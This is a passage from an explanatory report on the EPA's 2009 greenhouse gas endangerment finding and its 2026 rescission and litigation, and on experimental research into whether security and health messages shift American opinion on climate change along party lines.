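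The second part dealt with vehicles. In 2005 the cars and trucks that section 202(a) covers produced about 4% of the world's emissions of these gases and 23% of American emissions. Only China, the United States as a whole, Russia and India emitted more than these vehicles did. After making both findings, the EPA had to regulate, and it issued its first standards for passenger vehicles in 2010 and for heavier trucks in 2011.

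The *Lancet* commission reported seven months before the finding, but the EPA took its evidence mainly from assessments by the US Global Change Research Program, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the National Research Council. The petition was ten years old by the time of the finding. The petitioners needed a phrase that Congress had written decades earlier with smog in mind, and five justices who would apply the definition as written, but they did not have to persuade voters that climate change was a health problem. Medical researchers contributed through their studies of heat and air pollution, which the assessments drew on, and health groups later defended the finding in court.

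Accounts differ on how much else depended on the finding. The law firm Davis Polk describes it as the foundation for methane rules in the oil and gas industry, aircraft engine standards and some industrial permits. The Congressional Research Service says that only the vehicle rules depended on it directly. The EPA made a separate finding for aircraft in 2016, and it regulates power plants and oil and gas sites under another section of the Act. Both accounts can be true, because a rule can have its own legal authority and still rely on the evidence behind the 2009 finding. Carbon Brief's *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* quotes the aircraft rule, in which the agency relied on the "body of scientific evidence amassed" for the 2009 finding.

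### The rescission of February 2026

At Trump's direction, the EPA began a formal reconsideration of the 2009 endangerment finding in March 2025, according to Baker Botts' *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, and released a 302-page proposal at the end of July. The agency argued at that stage that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles and that climate science was too uncertain to support the finding. It based the second argument on a report by the Climate Working Group, five outside scientists the Department of Energy had engaged to criticise the mainstream account.

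Two environmental groups sued over how the department had set up the Climate Working Group. On 30 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's timeline, a federal judge ruled that the department had violated the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, open records and a fair balance of views.

The EPA's final rule, announced on 12 February, left out the argument about uncertain science. Officials may have seen that argument as a liability in court, but the reason they gave in EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) was that the agency had no authority over the matter and so had no need to settle the science. They did not find that the gases are harmless. They also warned readers not to take the rule as an endorsement of the 2009 analysis, about which the administrator still had "concerns".

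The rescission rests on three arguments. First, officials now read "air pollution" in section 202(a) to mean pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, as smog does. Carbon dioxide from a car in Ohio does its damage by mixing into the whole atmosphere, so on this reading the section does not cover it.

The second argument relies on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to restrict how the EPA could regulate power plants. Congress has paid for climate research since the late 1970s, but it has never directed an agency to write rules that cut greenhouse gas emissions.

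Officials also argued that the standards were futile. The agency's modelling suggested that even ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them.

Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), lawyers at Harvard, object in *Eliminating the Foundation* that the futility argument presents a scientific judgement as a legal one. They have a point, since nobody can say that an effect is too small to matter without estimating its size. Climate change also comes from many sources, and a regulator that may ignore each one because it is small can ignore nearly all of them. The majority in 2007 rejected a similar argument when deciding whether Massachusetts could sue, reasoning that governments usually deal with large problems in steps. The EPA's best reply is that a court could uphold the rescission on the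 meaning of "air pollution" alone.

The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* ruling, which the agency also cites, could hurt either side. It ended the practice of deferring to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law, so judges don't have to accept either the EPA's broad reading from 2009 or its narrow reading from 2026.

The rule repealed all greenhouse gas standards for cars, trucks and their engines, going back to model year 2012. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*, it also removed the related testing, reporting and credit-trading requirements. Limits on other vehicle pollutants, such as soot and the chemicals that form smog, remain in force, as does the aircraft finding. *Massachusetts v. EPA* also still stands, and only the Supreme Court or Congress can undo it.

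The agency also largely dropped health from its economic analysis. Its analysis of the tighter vehicle rules in 2024 included estimates of how they would affect health by reducing ordinary air pollution. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2026 analysis of the repeal left such estimates out.

The EPA has since withdrawn Biden's limits on greenhouse gases from fossil-fuel power plants. A New York-led coalition of mostly Democratic states and municipalities challenged the withdrawal in court on 1 October 2026 (Setty, 2026, *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules*).

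Companies could lose a legal defence as a side effect. In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously blocked a suit by Connecticut and other states against power companies over their greenhouse gas emissions, because Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating those emissions. That reasoning looks weaker if the EPA has no such job, and the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program expects that a narrow reading of the agency's powers could invite similar claims.

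### The court cases

Challenges to national air rules go to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Seventeen health and environmental organisations filed the first on 18 February 2026, the day the government published the rule. The case is named after the American Public Health Association, and the other groups include the American Lung Association and the Sierra Club. A month later 24 states sued, along with cities and counties, led by the attorneys general of New York, Massachusetts, California and Connecticut, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026).

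Others who sued for their own reasons included a trade association for electric vehicles, a large union, several Native American tribes and eighteen young people. The young people argued that the repeal violated their constitutional rights and religious freedom.

In April, sixteen groups also asked the EPA to reconsider. Both health associations, a doctors' organisation and a nurses' alliance signed Earthjustice's *Petition for Reconsideration of EPA's Final Rule* (2026). The 24 states filed a similar petition. The groups and the states both objected to the procedure, because the agency had relied on technical analysis it did only after public comment had closed, so nobody outside could challenge it. Their obvious target is the modelling behind the futility argument.

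Some of the challengers asked the court to wait while the EPA considered these petitions, and the agency opposed the delay. The young people asked the court to suspend the repeal in the meantime. On 5 October 2026 the court refused both requests, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. It ruled that the young people had not met the "stringent" test for suspending a rule, which is little indication of who will win the case. It also gave the parties 30 days to propose a timetable and format for their written arguments.

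The database showed no further ruling in late November, so the repeal was in force at the start of December 2026. The judges had not yet decided whether it is lawful.

Many lawyers expect the case to reach the Supreme Court. Jeff Holmstead, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026) who ran the EPA's air office when it refused the original petition in 2003, thinks Trump's officials want it to. He suggested that an early win in the D.C. Circuit might be "the worst possible outcome" for them, presumably because the Supreme Court has less reason to take a case the government has won.

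### What sixteen years of survival shows

The finding lasted a little over sixteen years, from December 2009 until the repeal took effect on 20 April 2026. The sitting president supported it for about eleven of those years, so Trump's two terms were the main test of its durability.

In Trump's first term, the EPA weakened the vehicle standards but left the finding alone, and it turned down petitions from two groups that wanted it reversed. Biden's EPA also turned them down, the groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit dismissed their case, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Attacks on EPA's Finding*. The fund took part in the case on the EPA's side, but it quotes the judges confirming that they had upheld the finding against earlier challenges by states and industry. Trump's 2017 security strategy had meanwhile dropped climate change without a hearing or a lawsuit.

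All five justices in the 2007 majority had left the Supreme Court by 2022, and the Court's rulings in 2022 and 2024 gave the EPA arguments it had not had in Trump's first term. Trump's second-term officials were also more determined, and it is hard to say how much each change mattered. Neither change has much to do with how many people think of climate change as a health problem.

Even then, the law slowed the EPA's repeal. Hegseth issued his Pentagon memo less than two months after Trump returned to office, but the EPA took nearly thirteen months to announce the repeal. It had to invite public comment and give up its scientific argument, and it must still defend the repeal in court.

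The same legal weight could make the repeal permanent. A future defence secretary can easily cancel Hegseth's memo, but if the Supreme Court rules that the Clean Air Act does not cover climate change, no later EPA can restore the finding without a new law. Congress has never passed any of the resolutions its members introduced to overturn the 2009 finding, but it has not written the finding's conclusion into the statute either.

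## Do security and health messages change minds about climate change?

Unlike the lawyers behind the endangerment finding, who had to persuade officials and judges, the campaigners had to persuade voters. Since about 2010, researchers have tested whether security and health messages can do that, mostly by randomly assigning people to groups, giving each group a different message, and asking everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between their answers probably comes from the messages.

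Security and health messages mostly have modest effects. People who read that cutting emissions would make the country safer tend to agree with that claim, but they seldom become much more supportive of climate policy in general. Republicans and Democrats sometimes move in opposite directions.

### Hope and anger

Matthew Nisbet, who had recommended the health message in 2009, helped run one of the first tests. In December 2010 he and his colleagues gave 1,127 Americans one of three articles, each about 610 words long, on the risks of climate change and the benefits of dealing with it. One article focused on the environment, one on public health and one on national security. The researchers sorted the readers into six groups by their existing views, from the Alarmed, who wanted to act, to the Dismissive, who denied that there was a problem.

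Researchers counted how often readers clicked on sentences that made them hopeful or angry. The health article produced the most hope overall, though the differences in hope between the articles were only marginally significant. It also produced the least anger, and the security article produced the most.

The Doubtful and the Dismissive made up 31% of the sample and leaned conservative, so they were the people the security argument was supposed to win over. They reacted more angrily to the security article than to either of the others. The two sentences that angered them most were both about security, one reporting that the Pentagon's latest defence review treated global warming as a key issue and the other describing limits on warming as a "win-win" for the climate and the country. Very few people in the other groups objected to either sentence.

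The researchers suggested that these readers may have felt that someone was using a value they cherished to sell a cause they rejected, or may not have believed the claims. They called this a possible boomerang effect, in which a message pushes its audience away from the view it argues for. They reported how the articles made people feel but not whether the security article reduced anyone's support for climate policy, so the effect remains only a possibility.

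The good result for health needs similar caution. Of those who read the health article, 57% found hope in a sentence about redesigning towns so that people can walk, cycle and take public transport. The benefits it listed included fewer traffic injuries and more exercise as well as less carbon dioxide, so someone could welcome the idea without caring about the climate.

Nisbet recalls in Issues in Science and Technology that he and his colleagues found these early results encouraging. Others built on them, including researchers at Cornell University, who recruited passengers on a Seattle ferry and described the effects of climate change on the ocean as a danger either to ecosystems or to human health. Right-leaning passengers were significantly more likely to support regulating the fossil fuel industry when they read about health.

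### From feelings to policy support

Other researchers asked about policy directly and found much smaller effects. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, ran two experiments with nearly 1,700 Americans. Each participant read a text justifying climate policy by one benefit: lower climate risk, economic gains, stronger communities or better health. The researchers then measured participants' support for government policy and their willingness to change personal behaviour and to act as environmentally minded citizens.

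The justification made almost no difference to any of the three. People who doubted that climate change was serious did not respond to the new arguments either. Some of them may have become less supportive of policy, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. Part of the design copied an experiment by Paul Bain and colleagues, who reported in 2012 that such messages could motivate people who deny climate change. Bernauer and McGrath could not reproduce that result.

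In *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, Singh and Swanson (2017) compared messages about national security, human rights and the environment. They found no overall effect on how important people thought climate policy was, though the results varied somewhat by party and ideology.

Matthew Eitel, then an undergraduate at Indiana University, surveyed 1,115 Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic and found a boomerang effect among Republicans. Those who read an article linking climate change to health or security supported climate policy less than Republicans in a control group. Republicans in the control group backed moving military bases threatened by floods and rising seas as strongly as Democrats did, but support was lower among Republicans who had read an article that gave climate change as the reason.

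Eitel's result comes from a student project and deserves less weight than the published experiments. Still, it resembles what happened at the Pentagon, where Hegseth banned climate planning but let commanders keep protecting bases from extreme weather. It also points to a weakness in many of these studies. Comparing a health message with an environmental one only shows which argument works better once the subject is climate change. Eitel's comparison suggests that, for some Republicans, any mention of climate change made the message less persuasive.

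### When the parties move in opposite directions

"National security" covers several arguments, and the retired officers of 2007 used most of them at once. Gainous and Merry (2022), in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, thought this variety might explain why earlier experiments with the security message had produced conflicting results. So they tested three versions separately: instability abroad, threats closer to home and dependence on foreign energy.

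The energy version had the strongest effect. It made Republicans more concerned about climate change on both of Gainous and Merry's measures, and Democrats less concerned. They concluded that campaigners would have to tailor the message to its audience or risk a backlash.

Opposite effects like these can cancel out in an average. Suppose a hypothetical survey of equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans scores their support for climate policy from 0 to 100.

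| Invented figures | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 80 | 30 | 55 | 50 |
| Energy message | 74 | 36 | 55 | 38 |

The message raised support by six points among Republicans and lowered it by six among Democrats, so the gap between the parties narrowed by twelve points while the average stayed the same. Campaigners who wanted less polarisation got it, but half of the narrowing came from Democrats losing enthusiasm. A senator counting voters who favour a climate bill would see no change.

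Campaigners could use online advertising to send the energy message only to Republicans, keeping the gain without the loss. But a president or a general who speaks on television reaches both parties.

It is unclear why Democrats reacted badly. Politicians have long used energy independence to argue for more drilling, so Democrats may have heard the message as a case for oil. The effect also depends on the type of policy. In a British experiment by Matthew Lockwood (2011), an energy security message raised support for expanding renewable energy but not for energy efficiency rules or climate aid to poorer countries. Unlike climate aid, domestic wind power reduces a country's need for foreign gas.

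### When opponents answer back

Most of these experiments tested the message without any opposing arguments. The political scientist James Druckman considered this a main weakness of Nisbet's studies and of most that followed. In daily life Americans also hear opponents stress uncertain science and high costs, so an experiment that leaves those arguments out will probably exaggerate a message's effect.

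McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, tested arguments for emissions cuts with and without opposing arguments. In early 2014 they recruited 1,591 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant read one of ten invented news articles. The basic version mentioned a new UN climate report and the many groups calling for emissions cuts. Four longer versions each added about 300 words on how cuts would help the economy, strengthen national security, fulfil a Christian duty to care for creation, or protect public health. The other five articles were copies of these with 142 words added at the end summarising the usual arguments for denying climate change.

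The researchers first asked about the specific claim in each article. On a seven-point scale, people who had read the security article rated the effect of emissions cuts on national security a full point higher than the control group did. When the denial text followed, the gain shrank to about two thirds of a point. The economic article produced slightly larger gains on its own claim, about 1.2 points alone and 0.8 with the denial text.

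The health article did much worse, which is surprising given how well the health message had done in 2010. Readers rated the health benefits of emissions cuts only about a third of a point higher than the control group did, and with the denial text the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between these two results was well within the range of chance, so they don't show that the denial text cancelled the health message. The message was weak even without the denial text. One possible reason is that many people already think cleaner air is good for them, so another article adds little.

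McCright and colleagues then asked more generally whether people believed in human-caused climate change, trusted the science, expected serious consequences, and wanted aggressive emissions cuts. The security, health and Christian messages did not strengthen any of these views. The economic message raised support for emissions cuts but did not strengthen the other three views. Members of military families, who might be expected to care most about security, reacted to the security article much as everyone else did.

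The denial text lowered all four general views, although it was less than half as long as the arguments for action. It affected conservatives most. The researchers estimate that it reduced support for emissions cuts by roughly 0.6 points among people who called themselves extremely conservative and 0.3 among moderates, and had almost no effect on the most liberal.

The sample was more liberal than the American public, and the denial text worked mainly on conservatives, so a representative sample would probably have shown a larger average effect. But the researchers wrote the text to summarise claims that most Americans had already heard, and reading it for a minute may have reminded conservatives of what they believed more than it persuaded them. McCright and colleagues similarly think the text activated conservatives' existing tendency to defend the industrial economy against its critics.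 If so, the result is better evidence of how easily opponents can undo a campaign than of how they first won people over.

### Nisbet changes his mind

By 2019 Nisbet had reviewed dozens of studies and decided he had been wrong. "I was once an advocate for framing research," he wrote. "Now I am a skeptic." He accepted Druckman's objection that his own studies had probably overestimated the effects of framing. Two experiments that included competing messages had produced mixed results, and another had found that neither health nor economic arguments changed attitudes, even without competing messages.

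He also drew on research outside climate change. Health researchers had tested for years whether people are more likely to use sunscreen, get vaccinated or quit smoking if a message describes what they stand to gain instead of what they stand to lose. Pooled analyses of dozens of these studies found weak effects or none. In 2017 Nisbet had served on a National Academies committee that reviewed research on science communication. The committee criticized research on framing for "conceptual murkiness" and inconsistent methods, which had led to a mix of promising and contradictory findings.

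Nisbet now thought it had been a mistake to urge social scientists to help fine-tune messages to advance policy goals. He suggested that scientists talk with people instead of trying to steer them, starting from shared identities and goals. Framing could still help set up such a conversation, but he warned that "there are no magic messages capable of overcoming strong beliefs".

The evidence supports Nisbet's lower expectations. He and Mooney had hoped in 2007 that new messages might overcome the political divide, and no experiment had shown anything close to that. His case for conversations is weaker, since he offers no experiments showing that they work better, and a scientist can talk with far fewer people than an advertisement reaches.

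### Larger tests since 2020

Some researchers have since found stronger results for health messages. In October 2020 one group asked 7,512 adults in China, Germany, India, Britain and the United States to compare pairs of short statements about climate change. The statements varied at random in emphasis (threat or opportunity), topic (the economy, the environment, health or migration), scale of the effects (from the individual to the whole world) and timing of the effects (now, 2030 or 2050). Participants chose the statement in each pair that made them more likely to support climate policy.

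Statements about the environment did well in all five countries, and statements about health did well in every country except Germany, where the result was unclear. Economic statements made no difference. Statements about migration did badly everywhere, which is a problem for the security argument because the retired officers had relied partly on the prospect of mass migration. Among Americans who were not worried about climate change, health and economic statements helped and environmental ones hurt, as campaigners had assumed since 2007.

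People had to choose one of two statements even if neither persuaded them, so the researchers learned which argument seemed better, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Because the statements were judged against each other, some of the advantage for health may only reflect how much people disliked the statements about migration. The pandemic may also have made health more prominent than usual.

Researchers have begun to run "megastudies", which test many messages on one large sample so that the results are comparable. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes an early one, in which nearly 250 researchers tested climate messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries.

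*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans, using messages that behavioural scientists and campaigners had submitted through an open call. It measured whether people would take steps such as joining a climate group, attending a demonstration or giving money, which is a harder test than asking for an opinion. One message was about health and repeated almost word for word the *Lancet* commission's claim that climate change is the biggest global health threat of the century. Another listed better health among several benefits of climate action.

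The researchers found two other messages especially effective. The most consistent message told people that collective action had worked before and that taking part would make them feel good. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points and was the most effective message among Democrats. The other described America's landscape as pure and sacred and asked readers to protect it from pollution. Both persuaded Republicans to take financial steps such as donating, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026).

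The message about sacred landscapes was still about nature, whereas the usual advice in 2007 was to change the subject for people who did not respond to environmental appeals. The result suggests that some Republicans will respond to an environmental appeal in moral language they share. But it is a single result, and there is evidence against a general rule. *Green and Good?* (2024), an experiment with 715 American adults, found that messages matching a reader's moral values did no better at raising support for policy. Messages that clashed with those values did seem less effective to readers, so campaigners may gain more from avoiding a bad match than from finding a good one.

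Health messages have also done well outside the United States. Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research, worked with climate opinion researchers on a trial in Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa in September and October 2025. According to AcademicJobs' *The Transformative Power of Climate-Health Messaging in South Africa*, the researchers randomly assigned 30,041 adults to one of twelve health messages, one of four messages on other themes such as the economy or nature loss, or no message.

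News outlets have reported the result in two ways. ThePrint's *Health vs. Heat* says health messages were twice as effective as others at shifting attitudes. Outlook Business' *Linking Climate to Health Doubles Public Support, Says Report* makes a far larger claim in its headline. A message that moves opinion by two points is twice as effective as one that moves it by one, but neither comes close to doubling support. ThePrint's version is more believable because large majorities in some of these countries, including 82% in Brazil, already wanted action.

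Potential Energy Coalition, an American campaign group, published a still larger study in June 2026. The Rockefeller Foundation (2026), which helped fund it, says that the group surveyed more than 83,000 adults in the United States, Canada and four European countries. Messages about pollution, health and household costs raised support by more than 10 points, and "net zero" was the least popular term tested. When the researchers set messages for climate action directly against opposing ones, the former won 57% of the time, according to BriefGlance's *Rockefeller-Backed Study Reveals Climate Messaging Strategies That Resonate Across G7*. That is a real but modest advantage over the 50% expected by chance. Both the campaign group and Wellcome have an interest in showing that messages work, so it would be sensible to wait for independent researchers to repeat the results.

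Security messages have had no comparable revival. The closest message in the recent studies is energy independence, which the Potential Energy Coalition also recommends to campaigners. Gainous and Merry found that the parties moved in opposite directions on that message.

### Why the results conflict

Studies disagree partly because researchers ask different questions. It is easier to make people feel hopeful than to make them support a carbon tax, and easier to persuade them that emissions cuts would help the army than that the country should make those cuts. The same pattern appears with messages unrelated to health or security. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) covered 10,527 people. Telling them how strongly scientists agree reduced their misperceptions of that agreement by nearly half a standard deviation on average, but only slightly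 increased their belief in climate change.

Studies also differ in what they compare a message with. Bernauer and McGrath compared one argument for climate policy with another, so they could have found no difference between the arguments even if each one helped a little. The Wellcome trial included people who saw no message, which makes an effect easier to detect. A campaigner who has already decided to speak about climate change needs a comparison between arguments, because it shows which one to choose.

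Most experiments show people a single message once, so they may understate what a campaign repeated over years could achieve. But Bernauer and McGrath point out that participants have usually already heard plenty about climate change from both sides and made up their minds, which would make any single message look weak. They also suspect that researchers who find no effect often don't publish, in which case the published studies overstate how well these messages work.

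*Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a systematic review published in 2026, found that people generally consider health messages clear and helpful, especially when the messages stress the benefits of cutting emissions. The messages also make people more aware of the threat and more willing to support policy, but their effects on how people live and whether they campaign for change are less consistent. Most of the studies took place in rich English-speaking countries.

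The reviewers also called for research on long-term results in real life, and the lack of it is the largest gap. McCright's participants took about nine minutes to complete the survey, so the researchers measured their opinions almost as soon as they had finished reading. Such an experiment cannot show whether a gain disappears within a fortnight or lasts until an election.

For now, health is a better message than security for American campaigners trying to reach doubters, mainly because it is less likely to annoy them. The evidence gives no reason to expect either message to close the gap between the parties. The experiments also leave out much of what happened in public life, where Americans heard both arguments from people they already trusted or distrusted. The next section covers those people and the parties they came to be associated with.

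## Why did neither message escape party politics?

Americans had already divided by party over climate change before campaigners began to talk about security and health. The sociologist Riley Dunlap, who tracked the split for Gallup, showed in *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (2008) that Republicans and Democrats were equally likely in 1997 to think that the effects of global warming had begun. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026) has the latest figures.

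| Gallup survey | Republicans who say the effects have begun | Democrats who say so | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 47% | 46% | 1 |
| 2001 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| 2008 | 41% | 76% | 35 |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 41 |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 |

About two thirds of the present gap between the parties had opened by the spring of 2008, a year after the retired officers published their report and before the EPA made its endangerment finding. Republican belief fell another 12 points over the next two years, as the new messages were spreading. Republican belief was almost the same in 2026 as in 2010, and the gap grew after 2010 because more Democrats became convinced.

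On other questions Republicans have kept moving away from Democrats. In 2001, 52% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats blamed warming mainly on human pollution. By March 2026 the figures were 28% and 90%. Only 6% of Republicans now worry a great deal about climate change, the lowest share Gallup has recorded. Pew also finds a wide gap, though it offers different answer choices, including that there is no solid evidence of warming. According to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026), 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans accept that people are the main cause.

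The gap on policy is as wide. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little. The parties have been at least 51 points apart on that question since Pew first asked it in 2018.

Some of this may reflect people changing parties. A Republican who worried about the climate in 2001 may now call herself an independent, which lowers the Republican figure although she has not changed her mind. The polls also cannot show what Republicans would have thought if nobody had mentioned security or health, but they do show that the messages failed to close the gap. There are four common explanations. Industry opposition and the environmental movement's choice of allies help explain why the gap opened, while the people who delivered the new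 messages and the policies they attached to them help explain why it stayed open.

### Opposition from industry

Companies that produce or burn fossil fuels would have to pay for emissions cuts whatever reason the government gave. Oil, coal and car companies backed the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group that campaigned against emissions limits from 1989 until it disbanded in 2002. By the time the retired officers reported, Americans had been hearing for more than a decade that the science was uncertain and that action would cost too much.

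Those arguments affect the parties differently. When McCright and colleagues added a short denial text to articles in favour of emissions cuts, it put off conservatives but barely affected liberals. Opponents can therefore widen the gap between the parties even if everyone hears them equally often.

Money alone does not explain the result. In the 2020 election campaign, Republicans spent $23 million on advertisements supporting fuels such as oil and gas, and Democrats spent $20 million on advertisements about preventing climate change, according to figures cited in *Framing and Source Credibility in American Political Discourse About Climate Change*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington (Calderwood, 2021). The two sides' advertising spending was close to even, though these sums leave out lobbying and donations.

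Industry opposition doesn't explain why the issue divided people by party. Coal states elected plenty of Democrats in the 1990s, and the industry had allies in both parties. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, co-sponsored the 1997 resolution in which the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy.

### The movement's choice of allies

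In a report for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger argues that environmentalism became partisan because of choices that particular people made and could have made differently. According to his summary, *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, climate scientists and environmentalists sought alliances with Democratic politicians in the 1980s and early 1990s but did not court Republicans, who were still receptive. This gave fossil fuel companies an opening to ally with Republicans themselves.

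Heninger thinks badly designed proposals made it easier for climate change to become a partisan issue. In 1993 President Clinton proposed taxing fuels by their heat content instead of their emissions, with exemptions for favoured industries. Republicans campaigned against the tax on their way to winning the House of Representatives in 1994. Clinton's government then agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, a few months after the Senate's 95 to 0 vote. Heninger points out that even in 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubt about climate science, so he believes environmentalists still had time to win allies on the right.

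The polls fit this account fairly well. Politicians in the two parties split in the mid-1990s, while their voters still agreed in 1997 and drifted apart afterwards, as one would expect if voters were following their leaders. Dunlap suspected this in 2008, and wondered whether John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate, who supported limits on emissions, would make ordinary Republicans more concerned about climate change. Republican belief in climate change fell sharply over the next two years. But McCain lost, and one losing candidate is a weak test of what a united party leadership could have done.

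*A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan* found "critical flaws" in Heninger's history and said it would not have passed as a conference paper. The hardest claim to establish is that a different outcome was possible. Heninger's comparisons with other countries and with the United States in the 1980s show that environmentalism can be bipartisan, but not that American activists could have kept it so once Republicans had turned against regulation in general.

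A simpler explanation is that Americans grew more hostile to the other party in general, and that this hostility extended to climate change. Resources for the Future's *Partisan Views* (2024) cites a 2023 Gallup survey in which 93% of Democrats had an unfavourable opinion of the Republican Party. Heninger argues that general hostility cannot explain the whole divide, because the environment has become more partisan than most other issues.

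If he is right, the campaigners of 2007 were trying to repair a mistake more than ten years old. They recruited generals and doctors, who were respected on the right but could not change the Republican Party's platform. The cause's most famous advocate was still Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president.

### Who made the case

Campaigners had counted on the credibility of generals and doctors, but Americans mostly heard the new arguments from Democratic politicians.

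Calderwood collected 3,413 mentions of climate change in spoken remarks by presidents from 1989 to 2018 and governors from 2017 to 2019. Republicans connected the subject with security in 18% of their mentions, compared with 12% for Democrats. Democrats connected it with health in 30% of theirs, compared with 22% for Republicans. But because Democrats made 80% of all the mentions, they also made 72% of those that referred to security and 84% of those that referred to health.

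The sample exaggerates this somewhat, because Calderwood included only governors from the United States Climate Alliance, a mostly Democratic group committed to cutting emissions. But some of the Republican mentions argued against climate policy. For example, he counted Donald Trump's 2017 claim that leaving the Paris climate agreement protected American sovereignty as a security argument.

Experiments suggest the speaker does matter. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications about Climate*, showed 1,850 Americans an appeal to cut emissions that cited either environmental harm or national security. The researchers attributed it to climate scientists, military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or no one.

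Republicans who read the security appeal from leaders of their own party were much less inclined to think that politics drives climate research, scoring nearly a full point lower on a seven-point scale. When the environmental appeal came from Democratic leaders, Republicans became more convinced that climate change was a hoax. Military leaders made readers in general more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security. The security appeal did worst when it came from climate scientists, because readers then became less sure that climate change was happening at all.

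These results should be treated with some caution. Each of the ten groups had about 185 people, and only some of them were Republicans. The researchers also tested many combinations of speaker, message and belief, so chance probably produced a few of the differences. Several differences were only marginally significant.

Calderwood ran a similar experiment with 601 people two weeks after the 2020 election and found no such pattern. He attributed a security or health message to a Republican or a Democratic governor. He expected Republicans to respond best to a Republican governor, especially on health, but they didn't. His study is weaker evidence than it looks because about 42% of participants failed his attention check, and he thinks the sample was too small to detect the effect. He also suggests that Americans see governors as less partisan than national politicians, so the governor's party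 may have had little influence on participants.

A Republican leader who made the security argument would probably win over some Republicans. But such a leader is hard to find, because a politician who speaks up risks losing the trust that would let him persuade them. Calderwood gives the example of Kevin McCarthy, then the House Republican leader, who faced an immediate backlash in 2020 over modest, business-friendly climate proposals such as carbon capture and storage.

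### The same remedy for a new reason

Military leaders in the 2019 experiment persuaded people that climate change threatened the country, but did not increase their support for laws to promote renewable energy. This is what one would expect if people had objected to the laws all along. Someone who opposes federal control of power plants has the same reason to oppose it after hearing that it is meant to prevent wars in the Sahel.

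Psychologists call a stronger version of this "solution aversion", in which people doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the usual remedy. Bolsen and colleagues cite experiments in which conservatives accepted climate science more readily when the message emphasised free-market solutions. If doubt about the science follows from dislike of the remedy, campaigners will achieve little with better arguments about the danger.

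Calderwood's study offers some indirect support. Republicans in it were less willing than Democrats to support emissions cuts, but just as willing to say that they would recycle, save energy at home and share car journeys, none of which required them to accept a new regulation. It is easy to tell a researcher that one plans to recycle, though, so the two parties may agree less than these answers suggest.

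Dislike of regulation cannot fully explain Republican opposition, because Republicans have not always disliked it. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed a major extension of the Clean Air Act that capped the pollution causing acid rain and let companies trade permits to emit it. Twenty years later most Republicans in Congress opposed a similar system for carbon dioxide. By then the policy had become tied to party identity, so the explanation again depends on allies and leaders.

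Of the four explanations, the fact that the remedies didn't change best accounts for how the security argument failed. Republicans tended to accept the argument when it led to something they already wanted, such as storm-proof bases, and to reject it when it led to emissions limits. But the unchanged remedies don't explain why they later turned against the Pentagon's own climate studies, which imposed no regulations.

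### How climate planning at the Pentagon became "woke"

In 2007 the retired officers used the reputation of the armed forces to support climate policy. In 2025 the military's association with climate policy began to damage its own programmes. After the Pentagon cancelled its climate studies that March, its spokesman John Ullyot said that "climate zealotry and other woke chimeras of the Left" had no place in its core mission, Scientific American reported. Conservatives use "woke" to disparage progressive causes, especially those concerned with race and gender, so Ullyot was putting research on floods and droughts in the same category as diversity training.

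Other officials talked in the same way. In April John Phelan, the Navy secretary, ended a Biden-era Navy climate programme. Axios' *From subs to bases, "climate change crap" has consequences for U.S. military* (2025) quotes another Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, whose approving summary was "less woke, more warfighting". But in a CNN story carried by the local station KION, one US official complained that colleagues were "stuck on the word 'climate'" and could not see the effect on operations.

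Campaigners had relied on the Pentagon's authority because it seemed nonpartisan, but then its own spokesmen treated climate planning as a left-wing cause. Retired generals may still argue for such planning, but they now contradict the civilians in charge of the Pentagon.

The health argument faced a similar problem for reasons unrelated to climate change. Calderwood notes that the Covid-19 pandemic may have made public health itself a partisan issue, since Democrats were more willing to accept restrictions. In 2007, a campaigner who quoted a public health official could expect a fairly neutral hearing, but after 2020 some of the audience would have associated the same official with closed schools and masks.

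### Security arguments for fossil fuels

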